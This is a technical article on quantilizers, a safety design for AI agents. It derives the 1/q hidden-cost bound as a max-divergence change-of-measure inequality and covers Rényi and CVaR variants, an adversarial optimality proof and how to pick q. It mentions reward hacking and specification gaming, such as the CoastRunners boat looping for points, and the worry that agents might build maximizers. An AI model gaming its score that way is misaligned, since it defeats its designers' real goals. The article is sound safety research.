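# Quantilizer cost guarantees as change-of-measure inequalities

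## Quantilizers, hidden costs and the divergences used to compare distributions

A quantilizer is a rule for choosing actions, a compromise between copying a trusted source of behaviour and maximizing a score. It ranks the actions the trusted source might produce by their score, keeps the best-scoring fraction q and picks one of those at random. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the rule in 2015 as a design for powerful AI systems that would be less likely to meet their goals in strange and harmful ways. Her first post on it is dated 28 September, according to GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* page, and a paper followed in 2016 at *AI, Ethics, and Society*, a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

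The rule guarantees that, on average, a quantilizer does at most 1/q times as much hidden damage as the trusted source would. This is an example of a change-of-measure inequality, which bounds an average under one distribution using a quantity computed under a second distribution and a measure of how far apart the two are. Other change-of-measure inequalities differ from the 1/q guarantee mainly in how much someone has to know about the damage to apply them.

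### The part of the score that is wrong

Taylor started from the expected utility maximizer, an agent that scores every available action by how good it expects the outcome to be and takes the highest-scoring one. This goes wrong when the score leaves out something that matters. MIRI's *New paper*, the post that announced Taylor's workshop paper, gives the example of a system that must make money on the stock market, without regard for whether it crashes the market. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several milder cases that have already happened, including a program that raised its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling one spot to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race.

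The proxy utility, U, is the score that the agent can compute. The hidden cost, c, is the amount by which U overstates an action's true value, so the true value is U − c. Taylor first defined c as the harm an action does relative to doing nothing, with a minimum of zero. By January 2016 Taylor had also described it as the overstatement in U, which is more convenient because U − c is then exactly what people want. Both definitions assume that c is never negative, which means that U can overstate an action's value but never understate it. Carey shows that the guarantee changes considerably without this assumption.

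Designers generally can't specify the hidden cost c. If they could, they would subtract it from U and have the agent maximize the difference. Carey specified one for an experiment with a pinball video game, where U is the in-game score and c is a fixed penalty for each time step the ball spends trapped between two bumpers. This was possible only because people already knew about the trick of trapping the ball there.

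Maximization makes ignorance of the hidden cost dangerous. An action that a trusted human takes one time in a million can have a hidden cost of a million and still add only 1 to that human's average cost. The proxy U can therefore look accurate across ordinary behaviour and be very wrong about this action. A maximizer chooses the action if U rates it highest, which might happen because U overstates its value.

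People who don't know c may still have behaviour they trust. The base distribution, γ, gives the probability that the trusted source would take each action. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. The hope is that c is small on average under γ, even if nobody knows which actions have a high cost. Carey's reason is that a good teacher who leaves something out of the explicit instructions has to convey it in the demonstrations. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the puzzles facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares γ to a heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Somebody who picks at random will very likely be fine, without inspecting any of the apples. The survey also raises the question of how anyone would estimate the expected error.

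### The quantilizer defined

A policy, π, is the distribution from which the agent draws its action. To define the q-quantilizer exactly, let G(a) be the total γ-probability of the actions that score strictly higher than a, and let T(a) be the total γ-probability of the actions that score the same as a, with a itself included. For q between 0 and 1,

$$\pi(a)=\begin{cases}\gamma(a)/q & \text{if } G(a)+T(a)\le q\\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma(a)}{q}\cdot\dfrac{q-G(a)}{T(a)} & \text{if } G(a)<q<G(a)+T(a)\\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } G(a)\ge q.\end{cases}$$

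The quantilizer goes down the ranking from the top, collecting γ-probability until it has a total of q, then divides by q so that the total is one. The middle line covers the cutoff, where the next action or group of tied actions has more γ-probability than is needed to reach q. The quantilizer takes only the amount needed and shares it among the tied actions in proportion to γ. The closed form in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) uses the same rule. By Carey's account, Taylor's workshop paper instead puts tied actions in an arbitrary order, so one may be included in full while another is left out. Under either convention, no action ends up with more than 1/q times its γ-probability.

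Suppose a human trader holds an index fund 70% of the time, trades on public news 25% of the time, and tries to corner a thinly traded stock 5% of the time.

| Action | γ | U | c | U − c | π at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the index | 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trade on news | 0.25 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Corner a stock | 0.05 | 12 | 15 | −3 | 0.5 |

The agent sees the columns for γ and U but not c. At q = 0.1, it first takes all 0.05 of the probability on the cornering action, then takes the remaining 0.05 from trading on news. Dividing by 0.1 gives each action a probability of one half.

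At q = 1 the quantilizer samples from all of γ, so π is γ and it imitates the trader, with an average true value of 1.8. At q = 0.05 or below it can only choose cornering, so it acts as a maximizer, with a true value of −3. Carey states that in general q = 1 gives imitation, and as q goes to 0 the quantilizer picks the best-scoring action in the support of γ, the set of actions with nonzero probability under γ. In the example, the average true value is 3.67 at q = 0.3 and 1.0 at q = 0.1. An intermediate q can therefore beat both extremes, but the best q depends on c, which the agent cannot look up.

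Quantilizing lowers the expected proxy score U. The 0.3-quantilizer has an expected score of 7, while the maximizer gets 12. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that this loss will be too large in practice, since the restriction applies to all of the agent's planning, harmless or not. The objection is strongest where U is mostly right. In the trading example, pursuing the maximizer's extra 5 points does more harm than good, but if cornering stocks were harmless, the quantilizer would be giving up those points for no benefit.

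The satisficer, an older alternative to Taylor's design, accepts the first action whose score clears some threshold. One worry about satisficers is that building a maximizer is an excellent way to clear a threshold. MIRI replies that building a maximizer is not obviously a good way to quantilize. If γ gives that action a probability of one in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer takes it at most one time in a hundred thousand. *Embedded Agency* points out, however, that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep the quantilization algorithm when it improves itself or builds other agents. The two points are compatible, because a quantilizer is protected against delegation only when delegation is rare under γ. If the trusted source builds powerful software every week, that protection is lost.

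### From an average under π to an average under γ

The density ratio, w, is the probability of an action under π divided by its probability under γ:

$$w(a)=\frac{\pi(a)}{\gamma(a)}.$$

For the 0.1-quantilizer above it is 0 for the index fund, 2 for trading on news and 10 for cornering. Its average under γ is always 1, because multiplying by γ and adding up just gives back the probabilities of π. (Over a continuous range of actions, densities take the place of probabilities and nothing else changes.)

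The expected hidden cost of the policy is the sum of π(a)c(a) over all actions. Write π(a) as γ(a)w(a), and the same sum becomes an average under γ:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]=\mathbb{E}_\gamma[w\cdot c].$$

In the example, the left side is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 15 and the right side is 0.25 × 2 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 × 15, and both equal 8. This step is elementary and common; for instance, *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) begins its proof of a Rényi inequality with it. It requires only that π give no probability to actions that γ never takes, a condition called absolute continuity of π with respect to γ. If the agent can do something the trusted source would never do, the cost of that action appears in no average under γ, so knowledge about γ cannot limit it.

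The identity expresses the expected cost people care about as an average over the distribution they know something about. That average is of the product of w and c, so the average of c alone does not determine it. In the example, the trader's own expected hidden cost is 1. If cornering accounts for all of it, that action must cost 20, and the 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is 10. If the index fund accounts for all of it, the quantilizer's expected cost is 0, because it never chooses the index fund. The result depends on whether c is large where w is large, which nobody can check because c is hidden.

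Every bound on the expected cost avoids this problem by limiting w and c separately. If w has a ceiling that holds for every action, it is enough to limit the average of c under γ. A looser limit, such as one on the average of log w or of w², allows w to be very large on rare actions, so large values of c must be rarer or smaller to compensate.

Learning theory uses change-of-measure inequalities to relate every distribution over predictors that a learner might arrive at to one fixed in advance, as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes. Robust statistics and optimization use them to find the worst-case average over all distributions near a reference model. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) covers this problem. Differential privacy is defined by a ceiling on the density ratio between a program's outputs on two datasets that differ in one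 record, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains.

### Divergences: how far the policy has moved

A limit on w needs a single number that measures how large w gets. Such numbers go by the name of divergences. They are zero when π and γ are the same and grow as π moves away, but they are not distances in the everyday sense, since exchanging π and γ generally changes the value. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, write a long list of them as functions of the density ratio. Four matter for hidden costs, with natural logarithms throughout:

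$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log w],\qquad D_\alpha(\pi\|\gamma)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_\gamma[w^\alpha],$$

$$\chi^2(\pi\|\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_\gamma[w^2]-1,\qquad D_\infty(\pi\|\gamma)=\log\max_a w(a).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average under π of the logarithm of the density ratio w. The Rényi divergence, D_α, has an adjustable order α, and the orders above 1 are the useful ones for bounding costs. The χ² divergence is the variance of w under γ, because w has an average of 1 under γ. The max-divergence, D_∞, depends only on the largest ratio. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) collects the links between them: KL is the Rényi divergence of order 1, the max-divergence is the Rényi divergence of infinite order, and D_2 equals log(1 + χ²).

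For the 0.1-quantilizer, the KL divergence is (log 2 + log 10)/2. The average of w² under γ is 0.25 × 4 + 0.05 × 100 = 6, so χ² is 5 and D_2 is log 6. The second column shows the 0.3-quantilizer for comparison, whose density ratio is 10/3 on both actions it uses.

| Divergence | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| KL (order 1) | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| D_2 | 1.79 | 1.20 |
| D_3 | 1.98 | 1.20 |
| D_∞ | 2.30 | 1.20 |
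| χ² | 5 | 2.33 |

The first column climbs with the order, and there is a simple way to see why. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) gives an equivalent form of the Rényi divergence as an average under π:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\|\gamma)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_\pi[w^{\alpha-1}].$$

Exponentiating the divergence gives a kind of average of the ratio w over the actions the agent takes, with higher orders giving more weight to large ratios. At q = 0.1, w is 2 half the time and 10 half the time. Order 1 gives the geometric mean of these two values, about 4.5. Order 2 gives the ordinary mean, 6. Order 3 gives the root mean square, about 7.2, and infinite order gives the maximum, 10.

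van Erven and Harremoës prove the general fact: D_α never decreases as α grows. They also identify when it stays flat. As long as the values are finite, D_α is the same at every order only if π is γ conditioned on some event, that is, γ restricted to a set of actions and scaled up to total one. The 0.3-quantilizer is exactly that, with "trade on news or corner a stock" as the event, which is why its Rényi column never moves from log(1/0.3). So is any quantilizer whose cutoff falls cleanly between two actions. At q = 0.1 the cutoff falls in the middle of trading on news, the two surviving actions have different ratios, and the orders come apart.

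A cap on D_∞ is therefore stricter than the same cap on KL. A cap of 2 on the max-divergence rules out the 0.1-quantilizer, while a cap of 2 on KL allows it. The gap between the two divergences is modest in this case, but it can be much larger. Suppose a policy raises the probability of one action from one in a million to one in a hundred and scales all the others down slightly. Its KL divergence from γ is only about 0.08, but D_2 is 4.6 and D_∞ is 9.2, the logarithm of ten thousand. If that action carries all of the hidden cost, the expected cost is ten thousand times what it is under γ.

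With infinitely many actions, the gap can be infinite. van Erven and Harremoës give an example on the real line where π has density e^(−2|x|) and γ is a standard normal. KL is finite, but D_α is infinite at every order above 1. Far from zero, the ratio π/γ grows roughly like e^(x²/2), so its logarithm has a finite mean under π while every positive power of it has an infinite mean.

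## The quantilizer's cost bound is a max-divergence inequality

A q-quantilizer never gives an action more than 1/q times its probability under γ, so its density ratio w is at most 1/q everywhere. Since the hidden cost c is never negative, multiplying both sides of w ≤ 1/q by c preserves the inequality. Averaging under γ then gives the guarantee:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]=\mathbb{E}_\gamma[w\cdot c]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c].$$

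So a 0.1-quantilizer has at most ten times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a hundred times. MIRI's announcement gives these two cases.

Nothing in the proof is special to quantilizers except the ceiling on w. Any policy with a largest density ratio has the same guarantee, with that ratio in place of 1/q. The max-divergence D_∞ is the logarithm of the largest ratio, so the general form is

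$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\le e^{D_\infty(\pi\|\gamma)}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c].$$

For a quantilizer, exp(D_∞) is usually exactly 1/q. It is smaller when the top-scoring action has γ-probability greater than q. For instance, at q = 0.02, the quantilizer based on the stock trader always corners a stock. The trader does this 5% of the time, so the largest ratio is 20 rather than 50.

There is a more concrete way to see why the bound holds. Since qπ(a) is never more than γ(a), the trusted source's behaviour splits into two parts:

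$$\gamma=q\,\pi+(1-q)\,\rho.$$

With probability q the source acts exactly as the quantilizer would, and the rest of the time it follows some leftover distribution ρ. The trader corners a stock in 5% of decisions and trades on news in 25%. Set aside all of the cornering and a fifth of the news trades, and that tenth of the trader's decisions has the same mix of actions as the 0.1-quantilizer. The trader's hidden cost averages 1 per decision, and this tenth of the decisions accounts for 0.8 of it. The average cost within the tenth is therefore 8, which is the quantilizer's expected cost. It could not have been more than 10, because a tenth of the decisions can't account for more than all of the cost. (With costs of either sign it could, since gains in the leftover part might cancel losses in the quantilizer's part.)

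The guarantee limits the ratio of the quantilizer's expected cost to the average cost under γ, so it still allows a high expected cost when that average is high. MIRI mentions that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose half of a trusted source's decisions gain 1,000 compared with doing nothing, and the other half lose 1,000. The source breaks even, but if c counts only harm relative to doing nothing, its average hidden cost is 500. At q = 0.1 the bound is 5,000, even though no decision can lose more than 1,000.

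### Any policy with the guarantee has the cap

In the 2015 post *Quantilizers maximize expected utility subject to a conservative cost constraint*, Taylor started from the guarantee and derived the ceiling on w from it. The constraint requires the policy's expected cost to be at most 1/q times γ's expected cost for every nonnegative cost function.

A policy that satisfies this constraint must have w ≤ 1/q at every action. To see why, suppose that π(a*) > γ(a*)/q at some action a*. The cost function that is 1/γ(a*) at a* and zero everywhere else has an average of 1 under γ. Its average under π is π(a*)/γ(a*), which is more than 1/q, so π violates the constraint for this cost function.

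If γ(a*) is zero, no finite factor gives a bound, because a cost on a* alone adds nothing to the average under γ. Carey points out that this rules out a guarantee for a large class of algorithms when the actions form a continuum, such as the angles of a steering wheel. If γ spreads its probability smoothly over the continuum, each individual action has probability zero. An agent that picks a single action therefore has no guarantee, even if it chose that action by weighing the proxy score against resemblance to human demonstrations. The quantilizer avoids this by randomizing over a set of actions that has positive probability under γ.

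The bound and its converse fit in a single formula, which Kurri, Kosut and Sankar (2022), in *A Variational Formula for Infinity-Rényi Divergence with Applications to Information Leakage*, prove for finite sets. In the notation of hidden costs it is

$$D_\infty(\pi\|\gamma)=\sup_{c\ge 0}\,\log\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]}{\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]}.$$

The formula comes from work on how much an observation helps an adversary guess a secret, but c can be any nonnegative function, including a cost. The max-divergence is thus the logarithm of the largest factor by which moving from γ to π can multiply an average cost. Guaranteeing a factor of at most 1/q for every such cost is the same as requiring D_∞ to be at most log(1/q).

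This equivalence depends on allowing every nonnegative cost. The proof uses a cost function concentrated on one action, and there may be grounds for ruling such functions out. Suppose the harm from a trade depends on which stock the trader buys but not on the second at which the order is placed. Then only the probabilities of the stocks matter, and a policy that always trades at the same second can satisfy the guarantee despite an enormous density ratio. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that merging actions in this way never increases a Rényi divergence of any order, so knowing that the timing is irrelevant can never make the bound worse. But this still requires knowledge about c, and if the timing does matter, the guarantee no longer covers the policy.

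### How tight the bound is

With ten equally likely actions and q = 0.2, the quantilizer picks one of the two top-scoring actions with equal probability. If the top action has a hidden cost of 10 and the others have none, the expected cost is 1 under γ and 5 under the quantilizer, which is exactly 1/q times as much. So no factor smaller than 1/q is valid for every cost function.

The expected cost equals the bound whenever all of the cost falls on actions whose density ratio is 1/q. In the trading example, this happens at q = 0.3, where cornering and trading on news both have a ratio of 10/3 and the expected cost is 3.33. At q = 0.1, trading on news has a ratio of only 2, so the expected cost is 8, below the bound of 10.

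If the cost of 10 falls on the third-ranked of the ten actions instead, the quantilizer's expected cost is zero. If it falls on one of the ten at random, the expected cost is 5 with probability 2/10 and zero otherwise, which averages to 1, the same as γ. Selection therefore adds no cost on average when cost is unrelated to rank. The factor of 1/q covers the possibility that costly actions have high scores. This is a serious possibility when c is the amount by which U overstates an action's value, since overstatement moves the action up the ranking.

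The proof does not use the proxy utility U. The same bound would hold for an agent that kept the bottom fifth of the ten actions, or one that let an adversary choose which fifth to keep. The guarantee therefore holds without anyone checking U, but for the same reason it is no evidence that the policy will achieve anything. U can still affect the size of the bound through the definition of c. When c is the overstatement in U, a more inflated proxy has a higher average cost under γ, and the bound is 1/q times that average. When c is harm relative to doing nothing, as in Taylor's first definition, changing U does not change the bound.

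### No outcome becomes more than 1/q times likelier

A cost function that is 1 when some event A happens and 0 otherwise turns the expected cost into a probability:

$$\pi(A)\le\frac{\gamma(A)}{q}.$$

A lemma in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) gives this inequality as the infinite-order case of a Rényi change of measure. Its proof sums the density ratio over the event and replaces the ratio with its upper bound. The inequality for events is no weaker than the one for costs, because applying it to each action separately recovers w ≤ 1/q.

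The event can also be an outcome that an action only makes more or less likely. In that case, c(a) is the probability that action a leads to the outcome. Suppose that cornering a stock crashes the market one time in ten, trading on news does so one time in a thousand, and holding the index never does. The human trader then causes a crash with probability 0.525%. The bound on the 0.1-quantilizer's crash probability is 5.25%, and the actual probability is 5.05%.

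The inequality is useful only for events whose probability under γ is less than q. At q = 0.01, an outcome that the trusted source causes one time in a million has a probability of at most one in ten thousand under the quantilizer. For an outcome that the source causes one time in fifty, the bound is 2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Choosing q therefore requires a rough estimate of how often the trusted source causes a disaster, and q has to be well above that estimate. Even then, the inequality covers only a single decision, and the density ratios multiply over repeated decisions.

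The same inequality limits how often a quantilizer departs from ordinary behaviour. If the trusted source breaks some rule 0.1% of the time, a 0.01-quantilizer breaks it at most 10% of the time.

### The sharper bound behind 1/q

The 1/q bound uses a single fact about the hidden cost, its average under γ. Suppose that auditors knew the whole distribution of c under γ: what share of ordinary actions cost nothing, what share cost 5, and so on, though not which actions these were. The most harmful policy with w ≤ 1/q would then give the full ratio of 1/q to the costliest actions until it ran out of probability. Its expected cost would be the worst-q average, the mean of c over the fraction q of γ where c is largest. In finance this quantity goes by the names conditional value at risk (CVaR) and expected shortfall. As a formula,

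$$\sup_{\substack{0\le w\le 1/q\\ \mathbb{E}_\gamma[w]=1}}\mathbb{E}_\gamma[w\cdot c]=\mathrm{CVaR}_q(c).$$

The proof is short. Let t be the cost at the edge of the worst fraction q. Because w averages 1 under γ,

$$\mathbb{E}_\gamma[w\cdot c]=t+\mathbb{E}_\gamma[w\cdot(c-t)].$$

Raising w to 1/q wherever c is above t never decreases the right-hand side, and neither does lowering w to 0 wherever c is below t. Actions that cost exactly t contribute nothing to the last term, so we can choose w on those actions to make its overall average 1. The resulting policy samples from the worst fraction q. Herdegen and Munari (2023), in *An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall*, use a similar comparison for quantities with finitely many values, then extend the result to every quantity with a finite mean. The identity also appears in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*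 (2015), which concerns agents that plan with a partly wrong model of their environment. There, w is the product of the model's errors along a sequence of events, and a cap on that product corresponds to 1/q.

The policy that attains the worst-q average is a quantilizer that ranks actions by c instead of U. A real quantilizer has an expected cost this high only if its proxy also puts the costliest actions first. The trader's proxy does, because both rankings put cornering a stock first, trading on news second and the index fund last. The worst tenth of γ consists of probability mass 0.05 at a cost of 15 and 0.05 at a cost of 1, so its average cost is 8, which equals the 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost.

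Multiplying the worst-q average by q gives the part of the total average cost that comes from the worst fraction q. This part can't be more than the total, so the worst-q average is at most 1/q times the mean. How far below it falls depends on how concentrated the cost is. Here are four ways to spread an average cost of 1 over the ten equally likely actions:

| Hidden costs of the ten actions | Average under γ | Worst-0.2 average | 1/q bound |
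|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on one action | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 on each of two | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 on each of five | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 on every action | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Someone who knows only that the mean is 1 can't rule out the cases in the first two rows, so 5 is the best available bound. Evidence that hidden costs are common and mild would justify a much smaller bound.

Herdegen and Munari recount how bank regulators made a related choice in the Basel III rules, replacing Value at Risk with Expected Shortfall as the reference measure of market risk. Value at Risk is just the threshold t, so it doesn't measure how bad things get beyond it. Unlike Expected Shortfall, it also isn't subadditive, meaning that the risk of two things together can exceed the sum of their separate risks. Suppose 10% of actions have a legal cost of 10, and a different 10% have an environmental cost of 10. At q = 0.15, the threshold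 is 0 for each kind of cost but 10 for their total. The worst-0.15 average is 6.7 for each kind and 10 for the total, so adding the separate averages gives a valid, if loose, upper bound. A team could therefore assess different kinds of hidden cost separately and add up the results.

Banks can estimate these quantities from records of past losses, and an AI developer could try to do the same by having people review a sample of the trusted source's decisions. With a thousand decisions, an estimate of the average over the worst 1% would rest on ten of them. An action that the source takes one time in a million would almost certainly be missing from the sample. The estimate of the mean would omit it too, but the action can contribute as much as 100 times more to the worst-1% average than to the mean.

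### The same divergence at every order

When the cutoff falls cleanly between two actions, the quantilizer's density ratio takes only two values. It is 1/q on a chosen set with γ-probability q, and 0 elsewhere. For any finite order α above 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_\gamma[w^\alpha]=q\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{\alpha}=q^{1-\alpha},\qquad D_\alpha(\pi\|\gamma)=\frac{\log q^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha-1}=\log\frac{1}{q}.$$

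The order of the Rényi divergence cancels, leaving log(1/q). The KL divergence and the max-divergence have the same value, because log w equals log(1/q) for every action the quantilizer can take.

If the cutoff lands in the middle of an action, the divergences at lower orders fall below log(1/q), as they did for the trader at q = 0.1. None rises above log(1/q), since w is still at most 1/q. Attaching a random number between 0 and 1 to every draw from γ, and using it to break ties in the ranking, restores exact equality. The cutoff no longer splits a draw, so the top fraction q of the numbered draws has divergence log(1/q) at every order. Ignoring the numbers afterwards gives back the ordinary quantilizer.

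Every bound in the family therefore applies to a quantilizer. Bounds that require a small KL divergence and bounds that require a small D_2 both apply with the value log(1/q). Someone who learns more about the hidden cost can switch to whichever bound best uses that knowledge without changing the policy. The converse fails for most other policies, because a KL divergence of log 10 does not bound the density ratio, so the factor-of-10 bound on cost need not hold.

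### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with fewer bits?

The quantilizer's divergence from γ is log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 3.3 bits at q = 0.1 and 10 bits at q = 1/1,024. This suggests an objection. *Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output* is the title of a 2021 post by itaibn0, listed on GreaterWrong. If the two are equivalent, quantilizing has whatever weaknesses come with running a maximizer and limiting how much it can output.

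A quantilizer and a maximizer with a small output are equivalent up to a roughly constant number of extra bits. Suppose a maximizer sees a long list of random samples from γ and outputs the position of the first one in the top fraction q. That position will usually be around 1/q, so it takes about log₂(1/q) bits to write. A maximizer with a small output can therefore do what a quantilizer does. Conversely, suppose γ produces random computer programs, so that a plan with a b-bit description has a probability of about 2^(−b). A quantilizer with q near 2^(−b) can then reach the best plan of that length.

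For a base distribution like this one, the objection is right, and the 1/q bound gives little assurance. Nearly all random motor commands make a robot twitch on the floor, so a quantilizer over random commands needs a very small q to do anything useful. Suppose the shortest useful plan takes 40 bits to describe and the shortest catastrophic plan takes 35. At q = 2^(−40), the bound on the probability of the catastrophic plan is 2^(−35) × 2^40 = 32, which is greater than 1 and therefore rules nothing out.

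The equivalence fails when a plan's probability under γ has little to do with the length of its description. Consider a system with one bit of output, where 1 launches a missile and 0 does not. A maximizer limited to one bit always launches if U favours launching. A 0.5-quantilizer also has one bit of selection, but if its base distribution γ is a human operator who would launch one time in a million, it launches at most two times in a million. A limit on output doesn't distinguish dangerous outputs from safe ones, whereas γ gives launching a low probability because the operator is reluctant to launch, and this keeps the quantilizer's probability of launching low.

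The 1/q bound needs a cap on the max-divergence, which limits the bits of selection behind every action. Capping the KL divergence is not enough. A policy can make a one-in-a-million action ten thousand times as likely and still have a KL divergence from γ of only about 0.12 bits. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence has q of about 0.92 and cannot make any action more than about 1.09 times as likely.

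Part of the objection still holds, because there is a limit on how far a quantilizer can safely improve on its base distribution. If trusted people would think of an excellent plan only one time in a billion, a quantilizer needs q near one in a billion to choose it reliably. The bound then gives no protection against any catastrophe those people would cause at least that often. A quantilizer is both useful and safe only if good plans are much more likely than catastrophic ones under γ.

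## Why the quantilizer is the best policy when only the average cost is known

The 1/q bound covers every policy with a density ratio of at most 1/q, including useless ones. Taylor proved that quantilizers are the best of these policies when only the average of the hidden cost c is known. The proof treats the choice of policy as a game against an adversary who chooses the costs.

### The game

The agent picks a policy π. The adversary sees π and picks a hidden cost c, which has to be nonnegative and to average at most k under γ. The agent then draws an action from π and receives U − c. The best value that the agent can guarantee is

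$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\substack{c\ge 0\\ \mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]\le k}}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[U-c].$$

The adversary represents the designer's ignorance of the cost function c. A designer who knows only k about c can't rule out any cost function that follows the two rules, so the designer can guarantee only the value under the worst of them.

Let t be the largest density ratio of π. The max-divergence inequality limits the expected cost to kt, and the adversary can reach this limit by putting all of the cost on an action whose ratio is t. (If no single action has positive probability, a small set of actions with ratios near t does almost as well.) The guaranteed value of a policy is therefore

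$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-k\,e^{D_\infty(\pi\|\gamma)}.$$

In effect, the agent's penalty for moving away from γ grows with the exponential of the max-divergence. Penalties based on KL divergence or finite-order Rényi divergences come from different assumptions about c.

The adversary sees the policy but not which action is drawn from it. If it could wait for the draw, it would put its whole allowance on the drawn action, and randomizing wouldn't protect the agent. This premise is reasonable for most hidden costs, because the harm a trade would do doesn't depend on the agent's random number generator.

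An agent with a single utility function never gains by randomizing, since the average of several scores can't be higher than the best of them. Alex Appel, in *Infrafunctions and robust optimization* (2023), gives this as the reason to expect a smarter agent to remove any randomness from its own design. In the game against the adversary, however, randomizing helps, because a large cost on any one action does limited damage to a policy that spreads its probability over many. Appel proves that an agent that judges its plans by the worst case over a set of utility functions, and updates that set in a particular way as it learns, has no reason to rewrite itself to optimize something else. This partly answers the worry that quantilizers would build maximizers. One commenter on the post objected that most of the difficulty is in justifying the assumed limit on the error. If plans to build a powerful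 optimizer fill the top of the ranking, it is hard to establish that the average error under γ is small.

### Filling the top actions up to the cap

Suppose the agent fixes the largest ratio at t. The penalty is then kt, so the agent only has to maximize the expected proxy score. This is the same maximization problem as for the worst-q average, with U in place of c, and the solution is the same. The agent works down the ranking from the top, giving each action t times its γ-probability until the total reaches 1. This gives the quantilizer with q = 1/t.

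So for any policy, some quantilizer has at least as high an expected score and no larger a penalty. Carey's post *When to use quantilization* (2019) credits Vanessa Kosoy with the point that varying t traces out the Pareto frontier between expected score and guaranteed cost.

Capping the expected cost instead of subtracting it from the score also leads to a quantilizer. If the cap is C, the best q is k/C. Jeremy Gillen, in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), thinks this is a poor way to choose q, because nobody knows where to cap an unknown cost, and would instead derive q from a measure of the proxy's reliability. Subtracting the cost from the score allows this, because the hidden cost is then in the same units as U and k measures the proxy's error.

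### The best q

Let u(s) be the proxy score at rank s, where s is the fraction of γ that ranks higher. The expected score of a q-quantilizer is the average of u from 0 to q, so its guaranteed value is

$$G(q)=\frac{1}{q}\left(\int_0^q u(s)\,ds-k\right).$$

Differentiating gives

$$G'(q)=\frac{1}{q^2}\left(k-\int_0^q \big(u(s)-u(q)\big)\,ds\right).$$

The integral is the area between the score curve and a horizontal line at the height of the cutoff. It is close to zero when q is small, and it grows with q. The guaranteed value therefore rises until the area reaches k and falls after that, so the best q solves

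$$k=\int_0^q \big(u(s)-u(q)\big)\,ds.$$

For example, if scores are spread evenly from 1 at the top of the ranking to 0 at the bottom, then u(s) = 1 − s and the area is q²/2. If the average hidden cost is at most 0.005, setting the area equal to 0.005 gives q = 0.1.

| q | Expected proxy score | Largest expected cost, k/q | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.1 | 0.875 |
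| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.025 | 0.875 |
| 1 (imitation) | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |

Halving or doubling q from its best value lowers the guarantee by only 0.025. But at q = 0.01 the guarantee is no better than for imitation, and at q = 0.005 it is negative. The proxy score, the only column a developer can observe, keeps rising as q falls. *Embedded Agency* warns that performance seems to improve as someone turns up the level of risk, until a failure that may be sudden.

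The stock trader's scores come in steps, so the best cutoff is at the edge of a step. With k = 1, the best choice is q = 0.3, which includes all of the cornering and trading on news. It guarantees 7 − 3.33 = 3.67, compared with 1.8 for imitation and −1 for the 0.1-quantilizer. Someone could calculate the best q from γ, U and k without knowing which trades are harmful.

Pure maximization is almost never best. If k is above zero, k/q grows without limit as q shrinks, so U would have to grow at least as fast. Carey's post notes that this requires U to have an infinite average under γ, and dismisses the case as pathological. Imitation (q = 1) is best when the ranking adds little, which means that the average score under γ is no more than k above the lowest score. In the evenly spread example, this happens when the average hidden cost is 0.5 or more.

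The adversary's choice of costs also shows that the quantilizer is optimal. At the best q, substituting the equation for k into G(q) gives G(q) = u(q), so the guaranteed value is the score of the lowest-ranked action that the quantilizer might take. In the example, that score is 0.9. Suppose the adversary gives every action above the cutoff a hidden cost of U(a) − u(q), and every other action a cost of zero. The average of this cost under γ is the area in the equation, which is k, so the adversary is allowed to choose it. No action then has a true value above 0.9, so no policy can average more than 0.9, even if the agent knows the costs in advance. The quantilizer guarantees 0.9, so no policy can guarantee more. (With stepped scores, the adversary lowers the top actions to G(q) instead, and the argument still works.) *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*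 (2014) proves a parallel result for a penalty based on KL, where the worst-case costs equalize the payoffs of all the actions, not just those at the top.

### Finding a value for k

The calculation depends on k, which the theorem doesn't provide. Gillen suggests treating k as a generalization bound, an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new cases like those it trained on. Developers could get such a bound by setting aside some of the labelled data during training, measuring the proxy's error on it, and adding a margin for sampling error.

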